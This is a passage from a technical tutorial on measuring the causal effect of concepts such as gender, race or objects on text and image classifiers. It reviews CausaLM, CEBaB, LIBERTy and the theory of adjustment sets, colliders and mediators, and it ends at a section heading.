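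Feder and colleagues judged that the technology of 2021 could not generate a text that differs from another in only one concept. Their method, CausaLM, instead changes how a language model represents the text. They used BERT, a Google model that turns a text into lists of numbers. A small classifier added to BERT can then use these numbers to predict something such as the writer's mood.

BERT learns by guessing hidden words and by judging whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM continues this training with two more tasks. In one, BERT's numbers must allow an added classifier to recognise a control concept, such as race. In the other, a second added classifier tries to recognise the target concept, such as gender, while BERT's own numbers change so as to make it fail. The quantity that training minimises is

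L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ × L(target concept),

where each L is the error on one task and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The minus sign applies to BERT only. The second added classifier still tries to reduce its error, which forces BERT to remove whatever information about gender that classifier finds.

Feder and colleagues then trained a new mood classifier using the altered BERT. They estimated the effect by comparing its predictions with the original classifier's on the same texts and summing the absolute changes over all moods. To check whether the forgetting had worked, they trained further classifiers to detect gender from the altered numbers, which did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

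To measure the true effect, they needed pairs of texts that differ only in one concept, so they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". Replacing "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he" changes only the gender. Replacing "Sara" with "Nia" changes only the race that the name suggests. For each concept, they made three versions of the data, each with a stronger correlation between the concept and the mood than the last.

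| Concept and its correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | Erasure without a control (INLP) | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender, 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender, 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race, 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race, 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

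CausaLM's estimates are never more than 0.04 from the true effect, but the relative error can still be large when the effect is small, as with an estimate of 0.046 for a true effect of 0.014. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a concept without protecting any other. It trains a linear classifier to find the concept in the model's numbers, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats this several times. Its estimates are far too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that it may erase correlated concepts along with the target.

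That explanation cannot account for the whole gap. In one version of the data, race had a correlation of only 0.005 with mood, yet INLP's estimate was 0.591, about 42 times the true effect. Much of this error more likely arises because the INLP estimate also involved a different kind of mood classifier, a logistic regression on a single list of numbers. Some of the difference in predictions may come from that change rather than from removing information about race.

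Varying only the controls is a cleaner test of their value. Feder and colleagues did this when they estimated the effect of a film-related topic on classifiers of film reviews. Adding a second control topic changed the estimates from 0.207 to 0.190, from 0.260 to 0.247 and from 0.605 to 0.607. One control seems to have been nearly as good as two, but the researchers had no edited reviews from which to calculate the true effect.

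The naive difference is mostly too low in this experiment, whereas for images it was too high. Much of this is due to how the two measures are defined. The true effect here adds up the absolute changes in the mood probabilities for each sentence, then averages over sentences. The naive difference compares the average predictions for two groups, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose there are only two moods, and swapping a man's name for a woman's raises the probability of joy by 0.1 in half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest. The probability of the other mood changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the true effect is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The average predictions for men and women are equal, so the naive difference is 0 even without confounding.

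The clearest case is an experiment in which Feder and colleagues deleted all adjectives from film and product reviews. This changed a sentiment classifier's probabilities by 0.397 on average, while the naive difference was 0.01 and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. Deleting adjectives makes positive reviews less positive and negative reviews less negative, so the changes largely cancel in the naive difference. Low values like this one therefore don't reliably measure confounding. Cancellation can't explain why the naive difference for race was 0.080 when the true effect was 0.014, because it can only lower the naive difference. Chance is a plausible reason, since race and mood were almost uncorrelated in those sentences.

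### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Template sentences are much simpler than most of what people write. CEBaB used real restaurant reviews and edits written by people. In natural reviews, the four aspects tend to share causes. A badly run restaurant may have both cold food and slow waiters, and an annoyed guest may complain about both.

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote these reviews, aiming to change a single aspect each time, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each edited text, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

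The edited pairs give the true effects on any classifier of these reviews. For a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars, changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the prediction by 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. People's ratings of the same texts rose by 1.84, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.72 stars. Service and ambiance affected the classifier's predictions more than they affected people's ratings. The classifier may have learned to treat bad service as a sign of other problems, which would be a real effect of correlations in its training data, but the experiment did not test this.

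The main comparison was between methods that predict how the classifier's five probabilities would change for one particular review. None of the methods could use the edited texts. The naive difference predicts the same change for every review. Two simple alternatives take the other aspects into account:

- **Matching** looks for another original review that has the desired value of the target aspect and the same values of the other three, and uses its score in place of the edited review's.
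- **Regression**, which the paper calls S-Learner, fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from all four aspects, and then changes one of them in the formula.

Both used aspect labels predicted by another model, so no one had to label each new review. The table gives the average errors for the BERT classifier, and lower is better. For error in direction, 0 means the predicted changes point the same way as the real ones, and 1 means they are unrelated.

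| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Naive difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The naive difference estimated the size of the effect only slightly better than a random guess. Matching was clearly the best at estimating size and close to the best at estimating direction. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the field needs better explanation methods. The result also supports adjustment, because matching compares reviews with equal values of the other aspects.

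Some of the naive difference's error does not come from confounding. The naive difference predicts the same effect for every review, so it would be wrong for many of them even if it equalled the true average effect. Comparing it with regression comes closer to isolating the error from ignoring the other aspects, because regression also uses only a review's four labels. Regression lowered each of the three errors by about a tenth. Abraham and colleagues did not compare the naive difference with the true average effect, so CEBaB does not show how large the bias would be, in stars, in an ordinary audit.

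On reviews, CausaLM did worse than the naive difference on all three measures, although it had come close to the truth on template sentences. The test disadvantaged it, because CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept from a text. It therefore doesn't distinguish between changing bad service to good and changing it to unmentioned. It also controlled for only one other aspect in this test. Even so, its success on templates is only weak evidence that it would work on reviews.

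The edits are not perfectly precise. Two people wrote separate edits for 176 combinations of review and goal, and the ratings of most pairs differed by no more than one star. That is good agreement for a five-star scale, but one star is more than the average effect of noise.

### Direction and ranking

The naive difference never had the wrong sign in the image tests, but these tests could hardly have produced such an error. The classifiers learned from images in which the concept was correlated with one class, and the naive difference came from images with the same correlation. Any effect a classifier learned therefore pointed in the same direction as the bias. The effect and the bias would point in opposite directions if, for example, a classifier learned that cars go with bicycles and an auditor then tested it on photos from a town with car-free cycling streets.

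Auditors often care more about which concept has the largest effect than about the exact size of that effect. Feder and colleagues' results allow a small test of whether each method ranks gender and race correctly, though each number comes from a separately trained classifier. In the versions with almost no correlation, the true effect was larger for gender (0.086) than for race (0.014), but the naive difference was larger for race (0.080) than for gender (0.020). The naive difference gave the correct order in the other two versions. INLP gave the wrong order in two of the three versions, and CausaLM gave the correct order in all three.

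The naive difference can also be used to compare classifiers, for example before and after retraining. It ordered the four bar classifiers correctly, but not the mood classifiers. When the correlation between gender and mood rose from 0.074 to 0.245, the true effect of gender nearly doubled, from 0.113 to 0.210, while the naive difference fell from 0.076 to 0.057. An auditor who relied on the naive difference would have preferred the classifier that depended more on gender.

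The image experiments tested one concept at a time, and the restaurant reviews had only four labelled aspects. A street photo can contain dozens of objects that tend to occur together, and none of these experiments measured how the errors from so many correlations add up or cancel.

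## Which concepts must be held fixed?

The adjustment set, meaning the concepts held fixed, has to leave some concepts out. Twenty yes-or-no labels have more than a million possible combinations, so most photos in a collection of 1,000 would have no counterpart that differs only in the car. Choosing the set requires some knowledge of how the concepts come about, because leaving out the wrong concept biases the estimate and including the wrong one can too.

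### Deriving the adjustment formula

In the causal model, chance circumstances U determine T and B, and the process g turns these and the noise N into an input. Setting T to a value t leaves B and N as they were. The input is then g(t, B, N), so

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = E[f(g(t, B, N))].

We can compute the average on the right separately for each value b of B and weight the results by how common b is. Because N is independent of U, and therefore of B, this gives

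E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ_b P(B = b) × E[f(g(t, b, N))],

where Σ_b means the sum over every value b.

The last step replaces these hypothetical inputs with observed ones. An observed input with T = t and B = b is also g(t, b, N), and its noise follows the same distribution as that of any other input. The average score of such inputs, E[f(X) | T = t, B = b], is therefore equal to E[f(g(t, b, N))]. The data must contain some of these inputs, which is the overlap condition. Subtracting the result for t = 0 from the result for t = 1 gives the adjustment formula:

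**Concept effect** = Σ_b P(B = b) × (E[f(X) | T = 1, B = b] − E[f(X) | T = 0, B = b])

For the street photos, the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.20, the true effect. The naive difference uses the same four average scores but weights them differently. It gives photos with a bicycle a weight of 0.8 among photos with a car and 0.2 among photos without a car, while the adjustment formula uses 0.5 for both groups. The difference in weights accounts for the whole gap between the naive difference of 0.56 and the true effect of 0.20.

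The derivation fails if the noise is related to T. For example, if most photos with cars came from dashboard cameras and most photos without cars came from phones, the camera would differ between the two groups even among photos with the same value of B. B would then have to include the camera, although few people would think of it as a concept.

### The back-door criterion

So far, B has stood for all the other concepts, and T has affected none of them. Pearl's back-door criterion identifies smaller adjustment sets and also covers cases where T affects other concepts. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain it with diagrams that have an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from T to the score is one that begins with an arrow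 into T. A set of concepts meets the criterion if

- T affects none of them, and
- holding them fixed blocks every back-door path from T to the score.

Holding a variable fixed normally blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A path with a collider is already blocked, and holding fixed the collider or anything it affects opens the path.

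The back-door path in the street photos is car ← busy street → bicycle → photo → score. Holding either the busyness of the street or the bicycle fixed blocks this path, so a concept does not have to be a cause of T to belong in the adjustment set. A busy street may also bring pedestrians, buses and shop signs, each with its own path to the score. One label for the type of street could block all these paths. Without it, an analyst would need a label for every object that the classifier uses.

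If a set meets the criterion, ignorability holds and the adjustment formula gives the concept effect. Cinelli and colleagues note that free software can find such sets once someone supplies the diagram. The data alone cannot determine the diagram. For example, the four groups of street photos would have the same sizes and scores even if cars caused bicycles to appear, but the bicycle's effect on the score would then be part of the car's total effect.

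### Concepts that are safe to leave out

A concept that is correlated with T and also changes the score, as the bicycle does, must be in the adjustment set unless another member already blocks its path. If the classifier does not use a concept, leaving it out causes no bias, and including it can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the classifier does not use parking signs, which appear in 95% of photos with a car and 5% of photos without one, whether or not there is a bicycle. An analyst who holds both bicycles and signs fixed has to compare 380 photos that show all three objects with just 5 that show a bicycle and a sign but no car. The estimate is still 0.20 on average, but if scores vary equally within every group, its standard error is about three times as large as when only bicycles are held fixed.

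Such a concept can also make bias worse. In linear models, Cinelli and colleagues show that holding fixed a cause of T that affects the score only through T divides any remaining confounding bias by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between that cause and T. With r = 0.8, the bias becomes 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8 times as large. This could happen if parking signs make cars more likely to be present and the analyst has no labels for bicycles. Holding signs fixed removes much of the harmless variation in where cars appear, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

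Whether the classifier ignores signs is itself a question about a concept effect. An analyst who doesn't know the answer should normally hold a suspected confounder fixed, as long as every comparison still has enough photos, because extra data can reduce the resulting loss of precision but not the bias from leaving a confounder out.

Other concepts change the score but are unrelated to T. Suppose darkness lowers the bicycle score by 0.3, half of all photos are night scenes, and cars are equally common by day and by night. Failing to hold darkness fixed causes no bias. But in a sample of 50 photos with a car and 50 without, one group will usually contain more night scenes by chance, which alone gives the difference in mean score a standard error of 0.03. Holding darkness fixed removes this source of error.

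The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for pre-treatment variables that are direct or indirect causes of the treatment, the outcome or both. This rule would allow adjusting for parking signs if they attract cars. When several sets of variables would remove the bias, Cinelli and colleagues prefer variables closer to the outcome over those closer to the treatment, which favours darkness over signs.

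### Mediators and colliders

A mediator is a concept that carries part of the effect of the target concept, T. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that predicts diseases from patients' messages. One disease causes a cough and a loss of taste, another causes a sore throat, and a bad cough can also cause a sore throat. If cough is the target concept, the analyst should hold loss of taste fixed, because it shares a cause with the cough. Sore throat is a mediator, so holding it fixed would remove the part of the cough's effect that passes through it.

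Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cough adds 0.3 to the classifier's score and a sore throat adds 0.4. Suppose also that 70% of people would have a sore throat if everyone had a cough, and 20% would if nobody had a cough. The total effect of the cough is 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5. The direct effect, which holds the sore throat fixed, is 0.3.

A collider is a variable that depends on two others, and holding it fixed makes those two associated. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the classic example of two unrelated diseases, either of which can put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those without one disease are more likely to have the other, since something must have put them in hospital.

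The sore throat is a mediator, and it is also a collider because it depends on both the cough and the second disease. Suppose this disease also causes a fever, which raises the score. Among patients with a sore throat, those without a cough are more likely to have the second disease, and so a fever. Comparing patients whose throats are equally sore would therefore understate the direct effect of the cough unless the analyst also held fever fixed. In general, to estimate a direct effect, the analyst must block the paths that confound the mediator and the score, as well as those that confound T and the score.

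A collider can also precede T. Suppose wide roads bring cars, bike-hire stations bring bicycles, and the locations of the roads and stations are unrelated. Photographers add the tag "city centre" when they see either a wide road or a hire station. Among photos with the tag, those without a wide road must have a hire station, so holding the tag fixed makes cars and bicycles negatively correlated. Statisticians call this M-bias because of the shape of its diagram. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes a debate over whether this bias is large enough to undermine the rule of adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment.

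The size of M-bias depends on how strong the links are. In Cinelli and colleagues' linear version, it is the product of the strengths of all four links, divided by 1 minus the square of the product of the strengths of the two links between T and the collider. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the bias is about 0.07 when every link has a strength of 0.5, and about 0.69 when every link has a strength of 0.8. M-bias is therefore negligible when the links are weak, but it can be as large as ordinary confounding when they are strong. If bicycles are labeled, the analyst can avoid the problem by holding them fixed too, which blocks the path again.

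### The true class and the predicted class

The true class of an input can be a confounder. In the street photos, the class is whether there is a bicycle, and in the images of coloured bars, it is the bar's orientation. In both cases, the class exists before the image does, and the analyst should hold it fixed.

In other data, the true class comes after the input. CEBaB's star ratings, for example, come from people who read the reviews. Suppose an analyst wants to measure the effect of service on a classifier and compares only reviews that readers gave four stars. A review that complains about a rude waiter and still gets four stars probably praises the food. The analyst would be comparing bad service and excellent food with good service and average food, so the effect of service would look too small. The rating is a collider here because service and food both affect it, so the analyst should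 not hold it fixed.

The classifier computes the predicted class from the score, so the predicted class is an outcome and never a confounder. Suppose an auditor treats a street photo as "predicted bicycle" if its score is above 0.8 and compares photos with the same prediction. Only the 400 photos with both a car and a bicycle score above 0.8, so that group has no photos without a car to compare them with. Among the rest, the photos with a car score 0.3 and those without one score (100 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.22 on average, so the difference is 0.08 instead of 0.20. However, Cinelli and colleagues note that if T has no effect and nothing confounds it, holding an effect of the outcome fixed still gives the correct answer of zero. When nothing confounds T, such a comparison can therefore test whether T has an effect, but it cannot measure the size of that effect.

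### When the collection itself creates the correlation

Choosing which photos to collect can have the same effect as holding a collider fixed. Suppose cars and bicycles each appear in half of 1,000 street photos, independently of each other, so 250 photos show both, 250 show only a car, 250 show only a bicycle and 250 show neither. Someone building a test set for traffic images discards the photos that show neither.

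| | Car | No car |
|---|---|---|
| **Bicycle** | 250 photos, score 0.9 | 250 photos, score 0.7 |
| **No bicycle** | 250 photos, score 0.3 | none kept |

In the remaining photos, half of those with a car and all of those without one have a bicycle. The photos with a car score 0.60 on average, and those without one score 0.70. The naive difference is therefore −0.10, even though a car raises every photo's score by 0.20. The bias formula gives 0.6 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.30.

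Holding the bicycle fixed would normally correct this. Among photos with a bicycle, the difference is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20, which is the correct value. But there are no photos with neither object to compare with the 250 that have only a car, so the adjustment formula can't be calculated for photos without a bicycle. The analyst can report the effect only for photos with a bicycle, or assume that it is the same without one. That assumption is correct in this example, but it would be wrong if cars hid parts of bicycles.

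If the collector had kept just 25 of the 250 empty streets, the naive difference would still be negative, at about −0.05. But every group would contain some photos, and adjustment would give 0.20.

Cinelli and colleagues discuss a similar reversal in medicine. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something else caused it, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Birth weight is a collider, so the comparison among small babies doesn't show that smoking protects them.

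### Total or direct effect

Whether to hold a mediator fixed depends on what the analyst wants to know. The total effect includes every change that follows from changing T. The controlled direct effect is the change in the score when T changes and the mediator M stays at some value m:

E[f(X) | do(T = 1, M = m)] − E[f(X) | do(T = 0, M = m)]

This can differ from one value of m to another, so the analyst has to choose a value or average over several.

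To test whether a classifier that rates job applications treats equally qualified men and women differently, we need to measure the direct effect of gender, with education and work experience held fixed. Even if gender has no direct effect, the classifier can give women lower scores on average because it rewards a degree that fewer women had the chance to get. The total effect includes this indirect effect, so it is the better measure of how much an applicant's gender affects the score overall.

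The total effect also depends on how gender influences education, which the classifier doesn't control. If that influence weakened, the total effect would shrink even if the classifier stayed the same. The direct effect is therefore more informative for an engineer who wants to know what the classifier responds to, while the total effect is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to use the classifier.

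### Natural or isolated effect

Some researchers define the effect of a concept to include the effects of concepts that usually occur with it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) call this the natural effect in *Text-Transport*, which studies how people react to texts. They compare the average response to texts that have an attribute, as such texts normally occur, to the average response to texts that lack it. Their example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. They argue that the effect of optimism without positive emotion would be hard to interpret, so they measure the two together.

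Their outcome is a reader's response, and they assign texts to readers at random so that the reader's age or politics cannot influence who reads what. A classifier has no such readers, so if we replace the response with a classifier score, the natural effect is exactly the naive difference. The 0.56 for the street photos then correctly measures how much higher the average score is for photos with cars as they normally occur, though not the effect of the cars alone. A company might want this number to predict how many more photos its classifier will flag if users start to upload more pictures of cars.

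Two years later, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael argued for the opposite choice in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2025). Machine-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language. If readers react badly, the natural effect doesn't show whether to fix the errors, the tone or both. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the errors while the rest of the language follows the same distribution in both groups. The isolated effect is usually more useful for an audit, because an auditor wants to know which concept is responsible.

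The natural effect also varies with the collection, as the naive difference did earlier, while the isolated effect of a car stays at 0.20.

*Text-Transport* is a method for estimating the natural effect in one collection from responses to texts in another. It weights each text by its frequency in the target collection divided by its frequency in the source collection. For example, to go from the original street photos to a collection where cars and bicycles are unrelated, photos with both objects or neither get a weight of 250 / 400 = 0.625, and photos with only one get a weight of 250 / 100 = 2.5. The weighted average response is 0.60 with a car and 0.40 without, a difference of 0.20.

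Nobody can count how often a particular text occurs, so Lin and colleagues estimated the weights in two ways. They trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart, and used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each text was after a description of each collection. In all three tests, the classifier's weights gave estimates of the average response that were closer to the truth than those from a simple baseline. The error was 0.02 standard deviations for product reviews, where the researchers knew the correct weights, but 0.26 for social media comments and 0.83 for sentences rated for emotion. GPT-3's weights gave a smaller error for the sentences rated for emotion (0.38) but a much larger one for the comments (0.94). These tests checked average responses rather than differences between texts with and without an attribute.

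The isolated effect also requires choosing which inputs to average over, because the effect of T may depend on the rest of the input. Lin and colleagues consider averaging over the rest of the text, either across all texts or only across texts that have the attribute. If a car lowers the score by 0.1 in photos with a bicycle and raises it by 0.2 in the others, the average over all 1,000 original photos is 0.05. Among the 500 photos that contain a car, 80% have a bicycle, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. Both averages use the same adjustment set, but they weight photos with and without a bicycle differently.

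These definitions differ in which other concepts may change along with T:

| Effect | Concepts that T causes | Concepts that share a cause with T |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or isolated | Stay fixed | Stay fixed |
| Total | Change | Stay fixed |
| Natural | Change | Change |

### Known causal graphs in LIBERTy

With real texts, nobody knows the causal graph for certain, so it is hard to check whether an adjustment set was right. In LIBERTy, published in January 2026, Toker and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the graph first and then generating texts from it. The benchmark has three graphs:

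- **Interviews with nurses.** Gender, race and age influence a nurse's career, including the type of licence, the department and seniority. All of these influence whether the nurse experiences violence at work, which the classifier has to predict.
- **Posts on a medical forum.** The patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and the disease influences seven symptoms. Light sensitivity and a blocked nose also influence headache. The classifier has to predict the disease.
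- **Job applications.** Gender, race and age influence education. Education and age influence work experience and socioeconomic status, and these lead on to certificates and volunteering. The classifier has to predict the applicant's quality.

The true class is a confounder in the medical posts, because the disease causes the symptoms. In the other two graphs, it is an effect of the concepts, so the analyst should not hold it fixed.

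Each concept has an equation that adds up the influence of its causes and some random noise, then rounds the result. For nurses, the sum for department is 0.4, plus 0.5 if the nurse is male, plus 0.4 times a race code, plus noise. One Black male nurse (race code 0) worked in the psychiatric department (code 2). If his noise was 0.8, the sum was 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing his gender while keeping the noise gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The nurse's licence also depends on gender, but the change was too small to alter it after rounding. GPT-4o then wrote a new interview from the updated values, with the same template and background facts.

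In the new text, the language model also changed details that no equation required it to change. For example, the male nurse had first trained for a higher licence, while the female nurse had not. The reference effects therefore include some accidental changes. The job applications have a further weakness, since human checkers could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended concept values in them.

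The job-application graph shows how few concepts an analyst may need. For the total effect of work experience, two of the seven other concepts are enough:

| Concept | Relation to work experience | Hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education | Influence it directly | Yes |
| Gender, race | Influence it only through education | Not needed once education is fixed |
| Socioeconomic status, volunteering | Share causes with it | Not needed, but may make the estimate more precise |
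| Certificates | Depend on it | Only for the direct effect |

To measure the total effect of gender, the analyst should hold nothing fixed, because nothing in the graph influences gender. The naive difference is then correct apart from chance. The direct effect is harder to measure because the analyst must hold education fixed. Being male and being older both raise education in this artificial graph, so among applicants with equal education, the men are younger on average. The analyst must therefore also hold age fixed, and the same applies to race.

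LIBERTy's reference effects are total effects, so they include changes that a concept causes through other concepts. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they did not train on LIBERTy's data, react less to gender, race and age than the models they did train. They suggest that the developers' later training reduced this sensitivity. For gender in job applications, GPT-4o's class probabilities changed by a total of 0.208, compared with 0.432 for DeBERTa, a small language model they trained on the task. But gender also acts through education in these data, so the smaller change may only mean that GPT-4o gives education less weight. The pattern also did not hold for race in the nurse interviews, where GPT-4o reacted more strongly than the other four models, with a change of 0.724.

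### How well existing methods did

Toker and colleagues scored explanation methods on two measures. Error distance combines errors in the size and direction of the predicted changes, much like the measures in CEBaB, and a perfect score is 0. Order-faithfulness, an idea from Gat and colleagues, is how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes to the same text raises the probability of each class more. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. The table gives averages over five classifiers and three datasets, except for concept erasure, where the averages cover only three classifiers and the medical posts.

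| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a model trained for the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on a model without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Text edited by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
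| Concept erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods differ in how they measure the similarity of two texts. All of them did better than having a language model edit the text, although Gat and colleagues had found the opposite on CEBaB. They had also proved that methods based on approximate edits always rank effects correctly if the edits give the right scores on average. The low order-faithfulness in LIBERTy suggests that the language model's edits did not meet this condition.

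The two methods that match on concepts are meant to hold all the other concepts equal, including mediators, so their target is closer to the direct effect, while the reference is the total effect. This mismatch probably adds to their error but is unlikely to explain most of it, because both methods had similar errors in the medical posts, where only headache depends on another symptom, and in the other datasets. LIBERTy did not test matching on confounders alone, which would have shown how much the correct adjustment set helps.

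The best method measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the true class. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier under study was also a trained DeBERTa and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o, so part of its success may come from the resemblance between the two models. The method also matches texts on numbers that its DeBERTa model computes from the text, and the target concept affects these numbers.

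## Why not hold the image or text itself fixed?

Instead of matching texts on numbers computed from them, an analyst could try to hold the whole input X fixed while comparing inputs with and without the concept T. Concepts such as a bicycle, a busy street or the tone of a review can affect the classifier's score only through X, and the analyst has all of X. Holding it fixed would therefore seem to remove every confounder, including those nobody has thought of, without a causal diagram or labels for other concepts.

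Holding the text fixed is sound in some other settings. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug works and has the notes that doctors wrote before choosing a treatment. These notes may be the only record of how ill each patient was. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such methods, gives their main assumption, that researchers can measure hidden confounders from text and adjust for the measurements. But the drug is not part of the text. When the treatment is a concept in the text or image itself, holding the text or image fixed also fixes the concept whose effect we want to measure.

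Goyal and colleagues reject holding the image fixed because pixels are "causally downstream from the concepts". Statisticians call such variables post-treatment because the treatment, T, affects them. The resulting problem depends on whether the analyst infers T from the input or T existed before the input.

### When the input determines the concept

In most audits, a photo counts as having a car if a person or a model sees one in it. Adjusting for X then requires this difference for every photo x:

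E[f(X) | T = 1, X = x] − E[f(X) | T = 0, X = x]

If x shows a car, the first term is f(x). The second term is the average score of photos that match x pixel for pixel but show no car. No such photos exist, so the difference is undefined. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* that two documents with the same words cannot differ in a property that the words determine.

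This is usually expressed with the propensity score, which *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defines as the probability of treatment given the observed covariates. Overlap requires this probability to be strictly between 0 and 1. With the whole photo as the covariate, P(T = 1 | X) is 1 for every photo with a car and 0 for every other photo. Overlap therefore fails for every photo, whereas in the collection without empty streets it failed only for photos with no bicycle. Collecting more photos doesn't help, because an exact copy of a photo with a car also has a car.

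In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The text determines whether an email is polite, but adjusting for all of it seems natural because the topic and writing level may be confounders and nobody knows in advance which aspects of an email matter.

### When the concept precedes the input

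T can also be something that existed before the input, such as a writer's intention. Gui and Veitch distinguish the tone a writer intends from the tone a reader perceives, then assume they are the same. Without that assumption, two writers with different intentions can produce the same text. Similarly, LIBERTy's job applications do not always reveal the attributes the program chose for the applicant.

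Suppose 100 people send the message "Please send the report by Friday", 60 meaning to be polite and 40 meaning to be curt. A classifier of angry messages gives all 100 a score of 0.3, because it receives the same words each time. Overlap holds for this message, but the difference between the two groups is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Other polite writers may have added thanks, which lowers the score to 0.1, and other curt writers may have added a complaint, which raises it to 0.7. The intention then has a large effect on the average score, but comparing identical messages cannot detect it.

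The same happens with any classifier. Once X is fixed at x, the score is f(x) whatever T is, so the difference in score between the two values of T is exactly 0 for every input that occurs with both. The average of these differences is then also 0, however large the true effect is.

In the causal diagram, every concept affects the score only through the input. Holding the input fixed blocks the bicycle's effect, as intended, but it also blocks the car's. The input is a mediator, like the sore throat in the earlier example, but it carries the whole effect instead of part of it. The measured effect is therefore zero. This is the correct value for the direct effect, the part that bypasses the input, but we already knew that concepts have no direct effect on a classifier's score.

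### What a regression reports

An analyst may not notice the problem, because software will usually produce a number anyway. A common method fits a model m(T, X) to predict the score f(X) from the concept label T and the input X, by minimizing the average of (f(X) − m(T, X))². It then averages m(1, X) − m(0, X) over all inputs.

The model m(T, X) = f(X) has no error at all. It gives T no weight, so the estimated effect is 0. But if the input determines the concept, many other models fit just as well. Let t(X) be 1 if the photo shows a car and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for any number k,

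m(T, X) = f(X) + k × (T − t(X))

also predicts every score perfectly, because T and t(X) are equal in every observed photo. The estimated effect is k. For the street photos, k = 0.2 gives the correct answer, k = 0 gives no effect, and k = −3 fits the data equally well. Only the form of the model or the way it was trained can favour one value over another. If T is a writer's intention and both intentions occur with the same text, the data do determine the answer for that text, but the answer is 0.

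Gui and Veitch warn that a model given both T and X may not use T. They therefore use a network with separate outputs for texts with and without the property, which forces it to use T. But each output must then also make predictions for the kind of text it wasn't trained on. When the outcome is a classifier's score, both outputs can learn f exactly, which makes the estimated effect 0. In Gui and Veitch's tests, where the outcomes were not classifier scores, a method that relied only on such predictions had a large bias, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect.

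TextCause, a method of this kind that uses a language model, has failed in two different ways. Tierney and colleagues tested it on political arguments that people wrote with or without intellectual humility, such as admitting that one might be wrong. Other people edited each argument to change only its humility, and readers gave 6,994 ratings of the resulting 1,830 texts. The edited pairs provided the true effects. The researchers then selected texts and adjusted ratings to make respectfulness a confounder, and built in an effect of humility. Across 100 such datasets, TextCause consistently estimated no effect, while a weighting method based on simple word counts came close to the true effect.

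Tierney and colleagues conclude that TextCause's internal numbers encoded humility itself, so the model predicted the same reaction with and without humility. They infer this from the estimates, arguing that some would have resembled the naive difference if the model had merely missed the confounder.

In a later test on product reviews, in *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026), TextCause did about as badly as the naive difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, its average error was 0.153 when confounding was weak and 0.237 when it was strong, compared with 0.151 and 0.235 for the naive difference. *The Confounder Trap* suggests that TextCause failed to keep the information about confounders because its training did not reward predicting the treatment. The two tests differ in many ways, but a method whose answer depends more on training than on the data might be expected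 to give zero in the earlier test and the naive difference in this one.

### Captions and embeddings

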